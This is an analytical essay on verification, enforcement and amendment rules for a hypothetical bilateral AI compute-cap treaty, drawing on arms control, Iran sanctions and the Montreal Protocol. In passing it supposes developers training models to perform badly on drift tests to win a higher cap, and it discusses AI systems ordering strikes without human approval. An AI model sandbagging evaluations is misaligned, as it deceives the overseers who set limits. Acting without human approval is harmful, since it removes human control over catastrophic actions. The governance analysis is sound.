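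Resident inspectors would see the purpose of a training run as well as its size, so they could enforce a ban on automated AI research or a limit on further training that makes a model much more capable. Few other designs could slow technological drift directly. The hypothetical agreement between X and Y contains no ban or limit of this kind, so its parties would have to add one first.

The INF Treaty is a precedent for on-site inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union. But reading an AI company's code teaches an inspector how to build its models, while inspectors at a factory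 gate can look for banned missiles without learning how to make them.

AI Frontiers replies that states can steal these secrets anyway, by hacking companies or bribing employees. That may be true of today's companies, but systematic access to every experiment, including the failures, would be much more useful than stolen fragments. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower's progress at first comes mostly from the leader's ideas. Open access would help the follower catch up faster if the agreement collapsed, which would shorten the response window.

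Resident inspectors would also miss a secret laboratory outside the companies they work in, so the plan still depends on a separate search for undeclared chips. Their advantage over visiting inspectors is that if Y locks them out, X knows the same day.

### Continuous monitoring and the dispute of 1963

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In larger treaties, an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. Such organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA, for example, keeps cameras and seals in nuclear facilities.

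The three researchers recommend the same approach for AI. A monitoring body would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and any anomaly would automatically trigger a visit by inspectors. The trigger would be automatic because states have tended not to demand special inspections of a violator with a powerful friend. This rule would help with non-enforcement. Inspectors would have visited Y's data centre even though X dropped its complaint to protect a trade deal.

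The treaty counts show what negotiators chose, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of how well each method worked. The analogy is also limited because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a monitoring body might struggle to hire anyone able to recognise a disguised training run.

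Even with good monitoring, X and Y would have to agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

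The quality of monitoring may deserve more attention than the number of inspection visits. Suppose instruments record 20 suspicious events a year, one of which is a violation, and inspectors cannot tell which to visit first. They would have a 15% chance of finding the violation with three visits and a 35% chance with seven. If better instruments cut the suspicious events to five, including the violation, three visits would give them a 60% chance.

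But better instruments would not end the argument. Opponents of the test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but supporters thought it would be hard to do in secret. Daley expects similar disputes over AI to be self-reinforcing. A country that feared spying would restrict access, which would increase doubt about its compliance, and critics would cite that doubt to demand more access. He recommends that both sides test the instruments together before their negotiating positions harden, and measure what sensitive information each device reveals as well as what violations it detects. Scientists did this for a later test-ban treaty, but their work took two decades.

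### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

Once X has proof of a violation, it still has to persuade a commission half of whose members represent Y. Snapback would remove that obstacle. The best-known example comes from the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted inspections, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return. The legal website Just Security explains that the negotiating powers worried that if Iran cheated, any permanent member of the Council could veto new sanctions. They therefore wrote a different procedure into Resolution 2231:

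1. A state in the deal notifies the Council that another has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return.

A veto could only end the relief. Russia and China could vote to continue it, but they could not stop Britain, France or the United States from vetoing it. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". It works like the WTO's rule that a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it, except that a single complaint can start this process without a judge.

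The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly every other Council member replied that the United States was no longer a participant and therefore had no right to trigger it, according to Just Security (2020).

Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), their letter said that Iran had more than 40 times the enriched uranium the deal allowed and that several hundred kilograms enriched to 60% were unaccounted for. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, which needed nine votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed with four votes. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have returned on 27 September, according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *Security Council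 Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

The procedure had worked as its drafters intended, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own promises to support trade with Iran and had skipped the deal's internal dispute process, which can take 50 days. Sedehi notes that the Europeans had made the same argument against Iran when it reduced its compliance after the American withdrawal. Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has nothing left to discuss. RUSI's *Snapback*, a commentary from a British defence institute, sides with the Europeans on the law. Its author knew of no earlier case in which permanent members had refused outright to accept the outcome of a Council vote.

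Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct the bodies that monitor them. The Council's sanctions committee needs consensus even to set an agenda, so it cannot add a company to its list or examine a violation. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council went a year without agreeing on experts for the monitoring panel. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed renewing the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The drafters made the penalty automatic but left its administration open to obstruction, and the North Korea sanctions lost their investigators in the same way.

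### Automatic penalties after the bargain has failed

By the time the Europeans used snapback, little of the Iran deal was left. The United States had restored its own sanctions in 2018, Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to RUSI's commentary, American sanctions had already scared most foreign businesses away from Iran, so the UN measures could add only limited pressure. In the compliance inequality, snapback raised q by making a response more likely, but L was lower because Iran had already lost most of what the response could take away.

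Snapback also failed to restore normal inspections. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). An automatic penalty can discourage a party from leaving an agreement it still values. The threat of snapback may have helped keep Iran within the limits until 2019, though the deal's benefits could explain its compliance equally well.

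An AI version would need benefits that one side could withdraw. For example, X might lift its controls on sales of chipmaking equipment when Y joins, and the controls would return if Y broke the rules. The process would also have to be faster, because a run at four times the cap could be over in 12 days, well before a 30-day deadline. Baker and colleagues suggest a precautionary pause, in which the suspected country turns off some or all of its AI data centres while inspectors investigate. With only two parties, though, X could invent a complaint and then refuse to continue Y's benefits. Requiring a technical panel to confirm the evidence first would reduce this risk, as long as neither government could leave its seats on the panel empty.

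### Chips that enforce the limit

Unlike snapback penalties, which a government has to apply, penalties built into hardware might take effect automatically. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are proposed devices that sit beside AI chips and check their work. In the strongest versions, a tamper-proof server stops running if the work breaks the rules. In a related scheme, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a licence, which is a signed message confirming that it has complied. Smuggled chips in a hidden data centre would soon become useless. Automatic penalties would address non-enforcement because no official would have to decide whether to punish.

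Phones are a partial precedent for locks on AI chips, because their security improved after years of attack. iPhones block unapproved software. Hackers often defeated this protection in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. However, a state that wanted to defeat the locks on AI chips would control the building that housed the chips and might employ the engineers who designed the locks. Research is also at an early stage. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, which would buy about 140 H100 chips at the price they use.

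Locks would not solve the problem of technological drift, since a chip could perfectly enforce an outdated cap. They would also give whoever issued the licences the power to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI developers. X and Y could require both governments to approve any shutdown, but then Y could block its own punishment. Under a milder arrangement, Y would issue its own licences while X watched, so X would learn about illegal computing without gaining the power to stop it.

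### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If an official in Y told such an agent to log one large training run as four small ones, it would refuse. The design could help against hollow compliance, because an agent that applied the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation would consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes humanitarian law norms.

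According to the article, the idea depends on solving several technical and legal problems. An obvious one is that Y could run a version of the agent without the restriction, and X would need the same inspections as before to find out. Y could also train its agents to apply its own interpretation of "training run".

The design might work better to support whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. This would partly replace the human informants lost as AI takes over research. People could remove this behaviour from the AI engineers, but anyone who helped could report the removal.

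### Destroying each other's data centres

Plan A relies on a much cruder threat, mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson's essay for Forethought describes American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese data centres in Canada, within America's. The threat is modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back.

Davidson thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence supports the opposite conclusion. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from striking first, but under Plan A it could stop the victim of cheating from punishing the cheater. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. If China joined the race instead,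 it would keep all of these.

Destruction might not make the race fair. The cheating country could first copy its models and methods to a safe place, and each country would still have the chips it had put in storage. In Plan A's 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States. If both lost everything except their stored chips, China would have a tenth as much as the United States. China therefore has less reason to carry out the threat than the United States does, and American leaders would know this.

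The victim's decision would depend on how dangerous it thought a race would be. Suppose a government rates the harm from losing control over AI at 100 and the harm from mutual destruction at 30. It should destroy the data centres only if that would lower the chance of losing control by more than 30 percentage points. The leader who signed the agreement might believe it would, but a successor might not. Even a few days of hesitation could give the cheater time to complete its breakout.

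One remedy Davidson raises is to let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wipe out much of the world economy. Removing human approval would also conflict with the unwritten understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026.

### Small penalties and large ones

Mass destruction is not a usable penalty for a training run that exceeds the cap by 10%. A penalty too large to use invites small violations, which can add up. The Iran deal had a milder form of this problem because its snapback provision could only restore all of the UN sanctions at once. The Europeans started the deal's dispute process in 2020, but the parties never convened the commission that was supposed to hear the case. The Europeans did not use snapback until 2025, weeks before it expired. They also had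 other reasons to wait, including the hope of saving the deal.

The compliance inequality shows why an agreement needs penalties of different sizes. Assume X detects 80% of violations.

| | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to Y if X applies it | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that X applies it to a small violation | 80% | 2% |
| Y's expected loss from a small violation | 6.4 | 1.6 |

If a small violation is worth 5 to Y, only the small penalty deters it. The small penalty is far too weak to deter a breakout worth 50, but the large one works if X is more than 62.5% likely to use it.

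Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses, from a request for clarification to a pause in computing. Daley adds extra inspections and the loss of access to the other side's markets. X and Y could agree at signing on a schedule that combines these responses.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Chip or electricity records do not match | Y explains within five days, and X gets an extra inspection of the site |
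| A run slightly over the cap | Inspectors stay at the site for six months, and runs there must stay below half the cap |
| A run several times over the cap, or refusal of all inspections | The suspect data centres shut down during the investigation, and controls on chipmaking equipment return |
| Strong evidence of a breakout | Both sides skip the earlier steps and use the treaty's emergency measures |

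The schedule should also cover uncertain cases. If inspectors find five separate incidents and each has a 40% chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one is real is 92%, but a rule requiring proof in each case would penalise none of them. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, so that a violator cannot avoid penalties just because each incident is doubtful.

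A rich state may treat a small penalty as a fee. WTO members may retaliate only in proportion to the harm they suffered, but Downs and his co-authors argue that a penalty must cancel the violator's gain. It should also rise with each repeat violation. The statistical studies that link enforcement to better treaty results support having penalties, but they do not show how large penalties should be or how quickly they should increase.

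### Which designs deserve trust now

| Design | Form of erosion it addresses | Should X rely on it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Hollow compliance | Yes, while large projects still need many people |
| Continuous monitoring with triggered visits | Hollow compliance and non-enforcement | Yes for counting chips, not yet for identifying what they compute |
| Resident inspectors | Hollow compliance and technological drift | Yes, if both sides accept the loss of secrets |
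| Graduated penalties | Non-enforcement | Probably, though the evidence is indirect |
| Snapback | Non-enforcement | Only while Y still has benefits to lose |
| Chip locks and treaty-following agents | Non-enforcement and hollow compliance | No, until hostile experts have tried to break them |
| Mutually assured compute destruction | Non-enforcement after a breakout | No |

None of these designs does much about harmful amendments, because X and Y could lawfully agree to weaken any of them.

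The designs with the best record rely on people and on things that inspectors can count. If X and Y had to sign within a year, they could track chips from the factory, place inspectors in the largest developers and data centres, and fix a schedule of penalties in advance. They could also fund attempts to break prototype chip locks and adopt the locks later if those attempts failed. Compute destruction is the least trustworthy design because nobody can test beforehand whether a government would carry it out. A government that relied on the threat might also neglect the smaller penalties it would actually use.

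## Rules for changing, renewing and ending the agreement

Inspectors and penalties enforce an agreement as its parties wrote it. If X and Y never change their cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, better training methods could make it 27 times looser within three years. But if they can change it easily, a government under pressure from its developers will ask for a higher one. The parties therefore need rules that let them update the agreement as technology changes without making it easy to abandon its limits.

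### Arguments for flexibility and rigidity

In a 2001 article on trade agreements, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that escape clauses can make agreements easier to sign and help them last. An escape clause lets a government suspend some of its obligations for a time. Governments cannot predict how hard domestic industries will press them in future, and a government with no legal way to give in temporarily may break the agreement or refuse to join. Using the clause must have some drawback for the government, though, or governments would use it constantly.

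Suppose Y expects to lose 10.8 if it cheats, as in the earlier example of when compliance is worthwhile. It complies in most years, when breaking the rules would gain it only 2, but cheats in a crisis, when breaking them would gain it 12. If Y could openly get the same relief by giving up 5, it would do so in the crisis and still comply in ordinary years.

Temporary relief works for tariffs because a government can restore them to the agreed level afterwards. It works badly for a compute cap because Y would keep any model it trained while exempt. X and Y could allow temporary relief from a reporting deadline, but they should not allow it from the cap.

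The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues for agreements of limited duration because governments that do not know who will benefit most may accept a trial period followed by renegotiation, even if they would reject a permanent commitment. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

The American farm waiver and the textile quotas both outlasted the problems that first justified them, which supports the case for rigidity. The prospect of a looser rule can also do harm. If Y's developers expect the cap to rise at the next review, they will buy chips for larger runs and then complain that the chips are idle. Renegotiation also lets each party refuse to renew the agreement until the other makes a concession on trade.

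### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example of a treaty that changed often and grew stronger. The original terms, printed in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs, used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Consumption then had to fall to 80% of its 1986 level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The parties later agreed to much faster cuts. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets a limit of 25% from 1994 and zero from 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential.

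They did this mainly through "adjustments", which follow a fixed procedure:

1. Panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts report before each review of the limits, which takes place at least every four years.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can decide by a two-thirds vote.
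4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after formal notice, and no legislature has to ratify it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting, they adopted an amendment that added new chemicals, but it did not take effect until August 1992 because governments had to ratify it. By the end of 2018, the parties had adjusted the protocol seven times and amended it five times.

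At first, the countries voting for an adjustment had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave large consumers great influence. The 1990 amendment, in the text published by UNEP, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and other countries. One clause of the original protocol favoured stricter limits, although the voting rule itself does not. Under that clause, the cut to 50% would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

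The protocol also put non-members at a disadvantage in trade. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption. A non-member could avoid the import ban only by showing that it met the same limits. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, and the 1990 amendment added a fund, financed by richer countries, to help them switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

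As companies replaced CFCs, the parties limited the replacements too. HCFCs replaced CFCs in many uses but also damage the ozone layer, so the parties capped them in 1992. In 1995 they tightened that cap by lowering a percentage in its formula from 3.1 to 2.8, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. In 2016 they added limits on HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The naval powers of the 1920s, by contrast, took eight years to limit their total cruiser tonnage.

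### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The protocol banned production of CFC-11 worldwide from 2010, so emissions should have kept falling. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had instead been rising for several years. Researchers compared measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry the gas. They traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to in and around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*. The gas appeared to come from new production, probably for insulation foam.

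CFC-11 emissions began to fall soon after scientists publicised the problem, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*. Park and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with the roughly 7,200 tonnes it emitted annually before the rise. NOAA (2021), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global decline to eastern China and concludes that the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

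The managerial school can claim this as a success, because exposure seems to have been enough without trade sanctions. But Beijing gave up very little, since illegal foam ingredients mattered far less to it than frontier AI would. The timing also does not prove that publicity caused the decline. The violation had lasted about five years before anyone reported it, and emissions from eastern China explained only part of the unexpected total. According to the University of Bristol, the parties responded by moving to monitor the atmosphere in more regions.

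### What AI lacks

CFCs had affordable substitutes, and some CFC manufacturers could profit by selling them. A company or army that wants the most capable AI has no equally useful alternative that the limit would allow. A government could offer older or specialised models, but the limited capabilities that made them permissible would also make them less valuable.

No country could gain a decisive military advantage by being the last to make CFCs. The harm from CFCs also accumulated slowly enough for the parties to correct a violation that had lasted for years, whereas Y could complete an illegal training run in under two weeks and keep the model. South Korean and Japanese stations could detect CFC-11 without China's permission because it drifts across borders, but a training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

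The trade rules would transfer better to an AI agreement. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so X and Y could deny chips to states that stayed outside the agreement and sell them to states that joined and accepted inspections. This would pressure a small country that hoped to attract developers, but it would do little to make X and Y themselves comply.

### Making a limit stricter by default

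There is no consensus on where a compute cap should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that only four name a level above which they would prohibit training. These levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The parties will probably need to revise whichever figure they choose.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto approval. The council's consensus rule, which Scher and colleagues present as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, can also keep in place a limit that has become too loose. If Chinese or American companies were benefiting from better training methods, their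 government could let every emergency reduction expire. The draft's research ban is meant to limit this problem.

The version of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lets a council of 15 countries change the compute thresholds. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority decides. This prevents a single country from blocking a lower cap, but it also lets eight countries approve a higher one. An exemption for medical models would need ten. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP also need the agency's approval, but a run is approved automatically if the agency neither responds nor extends its review within 30 days. The agreement could therefore loosen if the agency is overloaded and falls behind on reviews.

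When an agreement has only two main parties, a majority vote cannot break a tie, so the default outcome when they disagree matters more. The halving of CFC consumption, the EU's reversed voting on fines and the snapback of Iran sanctions were all designed so that restraint applied unless the parties voted otherwise. X and Y could do the same by agreeing to a cap that falls on a schedule unless both vote to stop it.

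Cutting the cap to a third of its level each year would match the lower estimate of how quickly training methods improve. The cap would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. If methods improved tenfold a year, a training run at the cap after three years would match a run at signing that used 37 times the original cap. That is a large increase, but a fixed cap would allow a 1,000-fold increase. If methods improved only twofold a year, the cap would become stricter than X and Y intended, and they could agree to lower it more slowly.

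A technical body could correct the schedule using the yearly tests that detect technological drift, as the MIRI draft also proposes. Developers who wanted a higher cap might train their models to do badly on the tests. The body should therefore train some models of its own within the cap, using the best methods its inspectors have seen.

### A rewritten cap and review clause

| | Original terms | Rewritten terms |
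|---|---|---|
| The cap | 10²⁵ FLOP for each run | 10²⁵ FLOP for all the training of a model, falling to a third each year |
| Lowering it faster | Both parties must agree | The technical body can order up to a tenfold fall in a year, unless both parties reject it |
| Raising it or delaying its fall | Both parties must agree | Both must agree, six months after the technical body publishes its evidence |
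| Data centres to declare | More than 1,000 H100 chips | A threshold that falls in step with the cap |
| Exemptions | No expiry date or overall limit | One year each, for a stated amount of computing, up to 2% of a party's total |
| Review | Every two years | Every year, and the scheduled fall continues if the parties disagree |

The expiry dates on exemptions would not be enough by themselves, as the textile quotas showed. Under the Montreal Protocol, exemptions for CFCs in asthma inhalers shrank as manufacturers found other propellants. But developed countries were still using exemptions for critical agricultural uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, more than a decade after the main phase-out date of 2005. The 2% limit would at least force a party that wanted a new exemption to give up part of an old one.

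The declaration threshold has to fall with the cap because a smaller run is easier to hide. An undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days for a run at the original cap, but only 11 days for a run at the cap reached by the third year. To keep the time at 290 days, X and Y would have to declare every cluster of more than 37 chips, and inspectors would have many more buildings to visit. The falling cap might therefore work for about three years. X and Y would need to use that time to agree on limits on research or on the number of chips.

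Y might refuse to sign terms that let a technical body tighten the cap over Y's objection. The tenfold limit is meant to make those terms easier for Y to accept. If Y still refused, X could accept a schedule with no faster option, which would be weaker but still much better than a fixed number.

### How the agreement could end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed the exit terms of eight treaties and treaty systems, including START, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None of them specified an achievement that would end the whole treaty. The terms dealt mainly with a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had met its goal. An AI agreement also needs terms for ending the limits on development if its parties intend to resume once development is safe.

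Finke rates possible conditions for raising the limit partly on how accurately they reflect whether the parties have dealt with the risks and how easily the parties could verify them.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race when the date arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Opponents of relaxation could stage incidents, and the safety of today's models says little about stronger ones |
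| A single global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose participation is essential could block it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts have not agreed on a test |

Even a precise safety test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If X and Y had made the first result their condition for raising the cap, they would have raised it too soon.

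Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions in time, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Setting the conditions later helps because researchers should know more about AI safety after five years than at signing. But a party that wanted to race could end the agreement just by rejecting both the conditions and the extension.

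A fixed end date also weakens cooperation before the agreement ends. In the earlier example, a party gained 3 a year from cooperation and would lose 27 if cooperation ended permanently. With five years left, a violator can lose only 11, and in the last year only 2.7. After allowing for imperfect detection and response, the threat of that loss can deter violations worth up to 4.4 with five years left and 1.1 in the last year, compared with 10.8 under an agreement that never ends. The effect would be smaller if both parties expected to renew.

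An open-ended agreement avoids the deadline but could outlast the danger. Whichever party gained from the freeze might refuse to relax it even after researchers had learned to build more capable AI safely. That would still be easier to fix than an agreement that ended too early, because the parties can lift a limit later but cannot recall a dangerous model once someone has copied it. X and Y should therefore choose an open-ended agreement and have Finke's new organisation propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would stay in force until both parties accepted those conditions. If Y would sign only a fixed term, a ten-year agreement would be better than none.

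The parties also need terms for leaving. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and it lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The state would have to give a year's notice and would lose its large chip clusters. It would also remain exposed to sabotage or military strikes if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms discourage withdrawal, but they also give a government good reason to stay and cheat, since it would lose its chips if it left openly.

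Finke suggests only four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members should be able to leave before that country caught up. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

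For X and Y, the better compromise is probably a long notice period and a smaller penalty for leaving. Y could keep its chips if it left, but it would have to obey the cap and admit inspectors for 12 months before leaving. X would then have a year to prepare, far more warning than a secret breakout would give it.

### Settling disputes under Plan A

Rules for changing the cap do not settle every disagreement. The critic who complained that Plan A has no procedure for disputes argues that this gap would also make governments less willing to sign. Agreements normally leave the parties less to bargain over, but under Plan A a disputed training method is banned if enough countries object, weighted by their bargaining power, so each dispute would be settled much as it would be without an agreement. The critic doubts the gap would be easy to fill, because a procedure that suited the United States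 would tend not to suit China, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

A member of the Plan A team invited the critic to propose something better and said the team might work on it later. The team also argued that even a loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. That does not answer the point about signing, because a leader about to put much of the economy within a rival's reach will want to know what happens when the two sides disagree.

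X and Y could solve part of the problem with a panel of three experts. Each party would choose one, and they would draw the third by lot from a list both had approved at signing. Developers would have to stop using a disputed method for up to 60 days while the panel decided, and its ruling would stand unless both parties rejected it. To prevent harassment, each party could demand only three pauses a year. The panel could decide whether further training counts as a new run, but it probably could not make either government give up a method that the government considered vital to its security. Those disputes would still go to the two leaders.

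### Who guards the technical body

A technical body that can lower the cap would face pressure from everyone the cap affects. Developers employ most of the people who understand frontier training, so the body would have to hire from them, and its staff might hope to return to those jobs. Governments could pressure it through appointments and funding. Under the MIRI draft, its head serves four years and can serve four more if the council agrees. Because the council acts by consensus, anyone who wanted a second term would have to please both the United States and China.

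A single term of seven years would remove that incentive. Officials should also stay in office until their successors arrive, so that neither party could empty the body as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body. The MIRI draft funds the body through contributions from council members, while the version on the book's website spreads the cost across all parties. A yearly fee on declared chips would be harder to withhold. A fee of $300 on each of two million chips would raise $600 million a year, enough to pay 1,000 inspectors $600,000 each. The parties should fix the budget and let the fee vary, because otherwise the body would earn more as the number of chips grew.

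The body could also become too attached to the restrictions, since its staff would lose their jobs if the agreement ended. Finke warns that some groups may work to keep an agreement in force after AI development has become safe. Publishing the evidence behind every decision would help limit bias in both directions, because outside scientists could check it. Another safeguard, used in the Montreal Protocol, is to separate the experts who assess the limits from the governments that vote on them.

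X and Y would watch each other for signs of influence over the body, but neither would object if both wanted a higher cap. Requiring a majority of the other member states to approve any increase could provide a check, much as the Montreal Protocol requires majorities from two groups of countries. X and Y might not give smaller states that power, but the six-month wait would still give legislators, scientists and chip-producing states such as the Netherlands time to object. The wait would not stop two determined governments, which could replace the agreement with a weaker one.
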